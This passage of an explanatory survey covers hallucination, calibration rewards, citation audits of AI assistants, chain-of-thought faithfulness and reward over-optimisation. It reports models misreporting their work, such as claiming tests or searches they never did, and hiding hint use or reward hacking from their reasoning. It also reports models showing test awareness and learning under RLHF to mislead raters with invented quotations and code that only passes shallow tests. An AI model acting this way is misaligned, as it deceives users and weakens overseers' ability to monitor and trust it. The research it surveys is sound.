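| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong scoring | With the penalty | "I don't know" |
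|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | 0 |

A model that is 60% sure should decline, and one that is 90% sure should answer. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay from 67% upwards.)

Some school exams have used negative marking for years, as OpenAI acknowledges. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold explicitly and using negative marking in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench. Adding a few special hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else. If tests don't state their penalties, no single model will do best on all of them, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy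 incentivizes hallucinations*.

### Two small models compared

OpenAI illustrates the argument with two models' SimpleQA results, including how often each declined to answer:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini's small lead in accuracy came from answering another 51% of the questions, which brought 2 points of right answers and 49 points of wrong ones. If both models knew the same facts, o4-mini's extra answers were right only about 4% of the time. Any penalty above roughly a twenty-fifth of a point per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

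Both of these models are small, though, and the flagship changed much less. Of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, gpt-5-thinking declined only about one in nine, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined two thirds. Perhaps small models can detect their limits more easily. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no Māori can decline, whereas one with a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

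OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also reports results on AbstentionBench, a test that includes ill-posed and unanswerable questions. gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, up from 44% for o3, but it still answered almost half.

### Is the scoring to blame?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that models don't guess at all, because they only compute the next token and never choose between answering and withholding an answer. On this view, rewards can change the style of what a model generates but not the need to generate something. The description of the mechanism is right, but "I don't know" is also made of tokens. Training can make those tokens more or less likely after a given question, which is all the argument of Kalai and colleagues requires. Even if the difference between declining 1% and 52% of questions is a matter of style, it is most of what a user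 cares about here.

It is harder to establish whether a model can say "I don't know" in the right places. To do that, its internal state has to differ between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 research by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. So a usable signal seems to exist, at least for that kind of question.

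Another objection is that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can agree with a computable ground truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise responded "I don't know". The two results are probably compatible. If every failure to match the truth counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know", no system can avoid hallucinating, but failing to answer does much less harm than inventing an answer.

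A more damaging criticism, made in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented answers without separating them empirically: the model can't retrieve the fact, or its training rewarded answering. The paper proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally ignorant in both cases, but an honest answer looks different. Without experiments that vary the incentive, the theory explains why models would be expected to guess, but not how much of their guessing comes from the scoring.

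Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can also help. They cite research in which RLHF and DPO reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A rater can recognise those errors, but not a wrong birthday for an obscure scientist.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An invented example with 100 answers:

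| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 25 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 15 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 points |

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.17$$

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust. The model in the example got 63 answers right, so if it had given 63% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

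The best-known evidence that RL harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after RL. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, and its calibration was worse after RL. The plots used the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D, not any confidence it stated.

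The formula for the optimum of RLHF suggests how training can make a calibrated model overconfident without any loss of knowledge. Suppose that a calibrated model gives B a probability of 60% and C a probability of 40%, and that right answers earn a reward of 1. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of B by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability from 60% to 92%. Choosing B more often improves accuracy, but the chance that B is right is still only 60%.

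The model may still be able to state its confidence in words. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 finding that RLHF models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. The studies they review on the reasoning models of 2025 have mixed results. Mei and colleagues found that these models were overconfident and could become more so when they reasoned for longer, but that asking them to examine their own reasoning could improve calibration. The AbstentionBench study found that training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining, but GPT-5 later did better than o3 on the same test, so reasoning models don't necessarily keep getting worse.

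### Changing the reward

To find out what RL itself does, researchers have to train the same model with different rewards. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) did this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using PPO to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After ordinary RL it declined 8%, and the other models also declined less often.

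The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by, for example, deleting a key fact. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the modified version omits where the list starts. A model trained the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. On unanswerable problems, the new reward was 1 for declining and 0 for anything else.

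| Model | Declined, ordinary RL | Declined, 10% unanswerable | School maths accuracy, ordinary RL | School maths accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

For three of the four models, adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the training data reversed the effect. The smallest model needed a larger share. With 30% unanswerable problems, it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions on average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also learned to decline questions in another subject. On factual questions without answers, such as where all aliens are located, the share it declined rose from 9% to 99%.

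This last result is less reassuring than it looks because Song and colleagues measured accuracy only on maths problems. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would also have scored close to 100%. The reward also leaves in place the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, because "I don't know" still earns zero on answerable problems, the same as a wrong answer. The models learned to recognise questions with something missing, which is a different skill from admitting they don't know a fact that people know.

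Damani and colleagues changed the reward on every question. Their model gives an answer along with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The reward therefore favors choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting confidence in it accurately. With a 60% chance of success, a model receives 0.36 on average if it reports 60% and only 0.20 if it claims certainty. For the birthday guess, the average reward for claiming certainty is about −0.99.

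The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. One of the baselines *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) used for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a reward based only on the Brier score, so it doesn't test the full reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

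| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RL with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

After ordinary RL, the model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model with that error rate would have the same calibration error if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer, and the AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with that. Ordinary RL lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA, but apparently only because more answers were right. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

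Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty that the prompt asked for. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinary RL model the same prompt, its calibration error fell only to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning. In a separate run on maths, the new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

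The models in both experiments are far smaller than any flagship, and developers may already use better rewards. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When OpenAI then asked questions about images but left the images out, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. The two models differ in other ways too, but the gap is large and in the direction we would expect from the reward. However, a model can notice that an image is missing, just as it can notice what makes the maths problems unanswerable, whereas nothing in a question about an obscure birthday signals that the model lacks the answer.

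### Declining too often

A model can also decline questions that it would have answered correctly. If it responds "I don't know" when asked for Einstein's birthday, it says nothing false but doesn't help the user. Song and colleagues found that training for caution can lower accuracy. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy on a set of 40 competition problems fell by 3 to 10 points, depending on the model. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across the answerable tests dropped from about 55% to 45%. Flaws in the training data may have contributed, since only about 87% of the o3-mini problems that the team checked by hand were properly unanswerable, and the rest rewarded the model for declining without good reason.

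Declining to answer may also have a commercial cost. Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports a prediction by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield that users would quickly leave a chatbot that admitted ignorance on 30% of questions. The 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini comes from a test of obscure facts, so a well-calibrated model would presumably decline far fewer everyday questions. But a developer that shares Xing's fear has a reason to keep its model guessing, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

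Tests differ in how they score needless abstention. Plain accuracy counts it the same as a false answer. An error rate doesn't penalise it, and neither does the recall figure from AbstentionBench, on which a model that declined everything would score 100%. The penalty rule falls in between. At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that is 90% sure and declines gives up an expected 0.6 points. But on hard questions, a model that never answers can still outscore one that does. With the same penalty, the SimpleQA results would give gpt-5-thinking −65 points per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini −56 and o4-mini −201, compared with zero for a model that never answers.

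That comparison is unfair to the three models because nobody had told them about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling a model the confidence threshold for answering and comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds. At zero, the model should answer everything. At 0.75, it should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. If it declines many questions that it reliably gets right at zero, it is too cautious. If it declines hardly any and many of its answers are wrong, it is still guessing.

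## Whether the stated reasons and sources support the answer

A correct answer can come with a bad argument or a source that doesn't support it. Evaluators therefore need to check four things separately: whether the conclusion is true, whether the stated reasons support it, whether the cited source contains what the answer attributes to it, and whether the stated reasoning produced the answer.

Suppose a user writes, "My brother says Sweden is in NATO. Is he right?" The model replies, "Yes, because Sweden joined in 2024," and cites a news article from 2023. Suppose also that the model would have said no if the user hadn't mentioned the brother's opinion.

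| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the conclusion true? | Yes |
| Do the stated reasons support it? | Yes, a country that joined in 2024 is a member unless it has left |
| Does the source contain the claim? | No, a 2023 article can't report that Sweden joined in 2024 |
| Did the stated reasoning produce the answer? | No, the brother's opinion did |

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors in answers about the news, describes a case in which Microsoft's Copilot accurately cited a 2023 article and concluded that Sweden hadn't joined NATO yet. The source supported the claim but was out of date. In another case, the search assistant Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. That reason doesn't support the conclusion, because the broadcaster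 hadn't covered the story.

A reader with enough time can answer the first three questions. The fourth requires an experiment, because a model's response doesn't show what it would have written given a different prompt.

### How tests score citations

Citation tests split an answer into claims, as tests of factual accuracy do, but check each claim against the pages the answer cites. Support, also called citation precision, is the share of cited claims that the sources back. Coverage, or citation recall, is the share backed by a cited source among all claims that need one. If an answer makes ten claims that need a source, cites sources for six, and the sources back five of those, support is 83% and coverage is 50%. If the answer kept all ten claims but only its safest citation, support would rise to 100% and coverage would fall to 10%.

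It can be hard to decide whether a source supports a single claim. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The journalist who checked the claim thought the difference mattered, but another checker might have accepted it. Neither score measures truth, so Copilot's outdated claim about Sweden would count as supported.

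WashU (2026) describes an audit of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Researchers ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between 13 March and 21 April 2026, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 verifiable claims and compared each claim with the cited pages. About 11% of the claims lacked support in those pages or contradicted them, although the cited sites were on average more credible than the ordinary results for the same searches.

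Overviews appeared in 13.7% of the searches, which works out to about 13 claims per overview. With 89% of claims supported, only about 22% of overviews would have had no unsupported claims if these were spread at random. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, so the true share is likely higher, but a reader still has a good chance of encountering one.

### Audits of news answers

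In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added their own. The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it. Journalists judged over 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

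The sourcing figure depends heavily on Gemini. In the full report, the EBU and BBC give rates of sourcing problems of 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the combined rate would be 18%. Gemini was about as accurate as the others, with all four assistants having significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, but readers had much less chance of checking what it told them.

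Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers and made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54%. For example, it told the American broadcaster NPR that it was "drawing from NPR sources" and then listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. The prompts may have contributed, because each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini followed this instruction only in its wording. Such claims might be less common when people don't name a preferred source, but the other assistants got the same instruction and made them in at most 4% of answers.

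All four assistants had other sourcing problems. ChatGPT answered a Swiss broadcaster's question about Chinese exports with many numbers that were in neither of its cited sources. Perplexity listed 19 links below an answer about an earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the claims. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. In one, Perplexity attributed a statement to Birmingham City Council that the BBC could not find anywhere.

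The judges had an interest in the outcome, since broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada, one of the participants, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. But journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresents their own organisation's reporting. Readers can also check many of the published examples, such as the sources missing from Gemini's list.

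The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among answers to the BBC alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

New flagship models don't explain all of this improvement. ChatGPT's sourcing got better even though the BBC lists GPT-4o as its model in both rounds. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between rounds, but the BBC also switched from the enterprise version of ChatGPT to the free one, and the search software around the model may have changed. Citations depend on which pages an assistant retrieves as well as on how the model uses them.

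More recent tests cover newer models but use other methods. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, with results close to those from other countries. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July, when it called for AI companies to be held accountable.

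Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports a much worse result. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent a month asking seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, with the exact address of at least one article for each. Of the 839 links he received, 311 led to an actual article, 239 were incomplete and 140 didn't work. The others were invented or led to sites that weren't news outlets. Only 142 links, or 17% of the total, led to an article that matched the chatbot's summary. These figures come from one demanding prompt and pool all seven products, including Opera's Aria as well as ChatGPT and Claude, so they don't show how a particular flagship performed.

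The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found better answers in 2026. For ten weeks from mid-July, it asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were generally right, but often incomplete or weakly sourced. One error shows why the reasons need to be checked separately. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total of 14,526 up to 1 August, subtracted July's 2,316 and gave 12,210. Both figures and the subtraction were right, but the answer was wrong because the total included arrivals on 1 August, which Gemini did not subtract.

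### Research-style assistants

Several developers offer research modes, in which an assistant searches for several minutes and writes a long report with many citations. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited these modes alongside ordinary AI search. They broke each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources actually supported it. Comparing the two records separates claims that no source supports from claims that cite the wrong source when another one supports them.

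The research modes were less overconfident and could cite very thoroughly, but they tended to give one-sided answers to debated questions, and large shares of their statements lacked support. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Even at 80%, a report with 100 citations contains about 20 that don't support the text, and the reader has to check all 100 to find them. These systems date from 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones.

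### Whether the reasoning shown produced the answer

Flagship models now often write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the final answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether this reasoning shows how the model actually reached its answer.

The researchers gave each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. They used six kinds of hint: a user's remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual mark beside certain options, an entry in the question's metadata, the answer placed in the code that would grade the test, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was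 there, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers then looked in the chain of thought for an acknowledgement that the hint had influenced the answer, and corrected the results for answers that would have changed by chance.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hints, it mentioned doing so 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

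The team also examined the effect of outcome-based RL, which scores only the final answer. As they trained a model on difficult maths and coding tasks, it mentioned its use of hints more often. The rate rose by 63% from its starting level on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers suggested by planted hints. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

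One criticism is that these hints were too easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is A" without working anything out in writing, so it can use the hint without mentioning it in its chain of thought. The research organisation METR tested this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), using hints that took several steps to decode. The chains of thought almost always showed the models using these hints. This suggests that a model that doesn't mention a simple hint can't necessarily hide complicated reasoning. Still, influences on everyday answers are often simple, like the brother's opinion about NATO.

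METR's reply also depends on models needing to write out difficult reasoning, and newer models need to do so less. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors with written reasoning switched off. Astra is also better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

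In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to reason about the question. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and Astra then gave the right answer. The example shows that a chain of thought can have nothing to do with the answer that follows it. It isn't evidence that Astra disguises its reasoning in ordinary use, because Astra was following instructions.

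Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during RL. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the content of the chains by grading them. So a finding from 2025 about how openly models reason may not hold for their successors, which can reason less openly even if their answers improve.

### False reports of work done

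When a chat model runs code or searches the web, its final message also describes what it did. "I ran the tests and they all pass" is a reason to trust the code only if the model ran the tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes two tests of such claims.

The first test uses coding tasks and measures how often the model's final message misleads the user, for example by claiming actions it never completed, tools it didn't have or checks it didn't make. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's. The second test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge in its final message that it couldn't search ten times as often as Astra.

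OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest behaviour and warns that the rates don't reflect ordinary use. The search test also tempts the model to pretend. In both tests, OpenAI left out the standard instructions it adds in its products to discourage such behaviour. The ratios also don't show how often either model misleads users.

In September, OpenAI reran slightly updated versions of both tests with two more models. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work nearly 8 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and failed to admit the missing search tool nearly 16 times as often. Among the small Luna models, the older version misreported its coding work more than three times as often as the newer one, and failed to admit the missing tool nearly three times as often. The agreement across three models makes it more likely that the improvement is real. But GPT-5.6 may have been easy to improve on, because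 OpenAI had found it more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. That is a different fault from misreporting, though the two could share a cause, such as too strong a tendency to finish the job.

OpenAI also had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's results and 19.5% of Sol's for low-severity faults such as overstating confidence or success. Astra's rate was 30% lower, a much smaller difference than the fourfold one on the provocative tasks. The two comparisons measure different things, because these flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI reports that deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that fell.

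Even the 30% may be too high. The monitor judged the models by their chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought reveal less about misbehaviour than earlier models' do. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer of the most serious flags than Sol. Test awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement in serious cases, but OpenAI doesn't report the same check for minor cases, where most misleading reports would fall.

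### Why rewarding the answer leaves the reasons unchecked

The formula for the optimum of penalised RL shows what happens to reasons when only the answer counts. Let $z$ be the reasoning and $a$ the final answer. If the reward depends only on $a$, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(z,a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

All chains of reasoning that end in the same answer get the same factor, so their proportions relative to one another stay as they were:

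$$\pi^*(z \mid x,a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,a)$$

Suppose that before training, a model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning 30% of the time and by faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. If training raises the share of right answers to 95% without changing the ratio of sound to faulty reasoning among them, right answers with sound reasoning will rise from 30% to about 71% of all answers, and right answers with faulty reasoning from 10% to about 24%.

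Actual training covers many problems at once, and sound methods work on more of them than faulty ones do, so RL should favour sound methods overall. This may be why outcome-based RL has made models so much better at mathematics. But sound methods lose this advantage wherever a shortcut earns the reward just as often. In Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints, the shortcut was the only way to earn the reward.

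### Rewards for sound steps and real evidence

An alternative is to score the steps as well. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems as right or wrong, and trained a reward model on the labels. When they used it to choose among many solutions to each problem, the chosen solution had the right final answer for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers alone. They didn't use it as a reward in RL, where the model writing the solutions could have learned to write wrong steps that still scored well.

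*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies RL to whole proofs. A verifier model grades each proof as sound, sound with minor flaws or fatally flawed, and lists the faults it finds. Because the verifier could earn reward by inventing faults, another check assesses whether the listed faults are real. The model that writes the proofs earns reward for good proofs and for assessing its own work accurately. This method suits mathematics because a proof contains everything a grader needs, whereas grading an answer about whether two medicines are safe together requires evidence from outside the text.

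GopherCite, a DeepMind model described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), was an early attempt to provide such evidence. It had to support each answer with a quotation from a web page, and a filter like those used for JSON allowed only wording that appeared on the page. The filter prevented invented quotations but not irrelevant ones, so raters judged whether each quotation supported the answer, and their preferences supplied the reward. Raters found the answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for longer explanations. When the model could decline the third of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

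Raters may still approve a quotation that only sounds relevant. *DR Tulu* (2025), from Ai2 and its partners, uses rubrics to train an open model that writes long research reports. The rubrics change during training to include information the model has newly found, so a judge model doesn't have to rely only on its own knowledge. The reward still depends on the judge model interpreting the evidence correctly.

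None of these rewards makes a model disclose what influenced its answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tried to train this disclosure directly in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They first used SFT to teach a small model to disclose when a hint had influenced its answer, then ran RL that rewarded it for following misleading hints. Afterwards, 6% of its answers exploited a hint without disclosing it, compared with 88% for a model trained without the SFT stage. The model still followed misleading hints, but the SFT stage made their influence visible in its reasoning.

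## What raters approve of, and what is correct

RLHF depends on people approving of good answers more often than bad ones. They don't have to be right every time, because a reward model learns from thousands of ratings and random mistakes largely cancel out. But when raters share a bias, their mistakes add up. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more ratings only teach the reward model that preference more precisely.

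To test whether raters approve of correct answers more than wrong ones, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the raters have to work it out. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. For question answering, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. For programming, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python code. Each model went through SFT and then RL with PPO.

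The team ran RL on the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

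Raters then judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which version produced each one. They had three minutes per question or ten per program, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
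| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. The last row covers only tasks that both versions got wrong, so easier questions can't explain the increase. After RL with the reward from judged arguments, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

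The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RL. Before RL, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RL, the arguments were more consistent. In one, the model made up quotations full of figures about the economics of open-access publishing, and a rater cited those figures as a reason to agree. The programs were also harder to read after RL and better at passing the tests that raters wrote. One faulty program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set.

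### Objections to the experiment

The time limit was severe, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The raters therefore had to rely on the model's argument more than a careful reader would. But large-scale ratings are often hasty too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that public comparison sites collect votes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each.

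The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than it looks, because the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests and learned to write programs that pass such tests. The run with Arena votes is more informative because developers use such votes to train and evaluate models.

The team's checks make it unlikely that a faulty training set-up or tired raters explain the pattern. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after RL (558 seconds compared with 540), and error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the run.

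We can infer little about current flagships from the size of this effect. The models tested were small and often couldn't find the right answer, so improving the argument was the easier way to earn approval. A flagship that can solve the problem can earn approval by answering correctly. The mechanism should still matter for questions that are hard for the model and take raters too long to check.

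### When more training makes answers worse

Even a reward that tracks quality well at first can stop doing so as training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues called this over-optimisation. Measuring it with human raters would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised answers against a proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

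The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for RL as

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/b - 1}$. The gain is back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With $\alpha = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gain is 1.0 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, falls to 0.98 at a distance of 5 and vanishes at 7.4. Beyond that point, the model is worse than before RL, though its training score is the highest yet.

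This happens because the proxy scores some answers accurately and overrates others. Early in training, most of the answers that gain probability are better. Later, the answers with the highest scores are increasingly those that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues found the same problem with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. Methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model, follow a similar curve when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. So the problem comes from optimising against an imperfect measure and isn't specific to RL.

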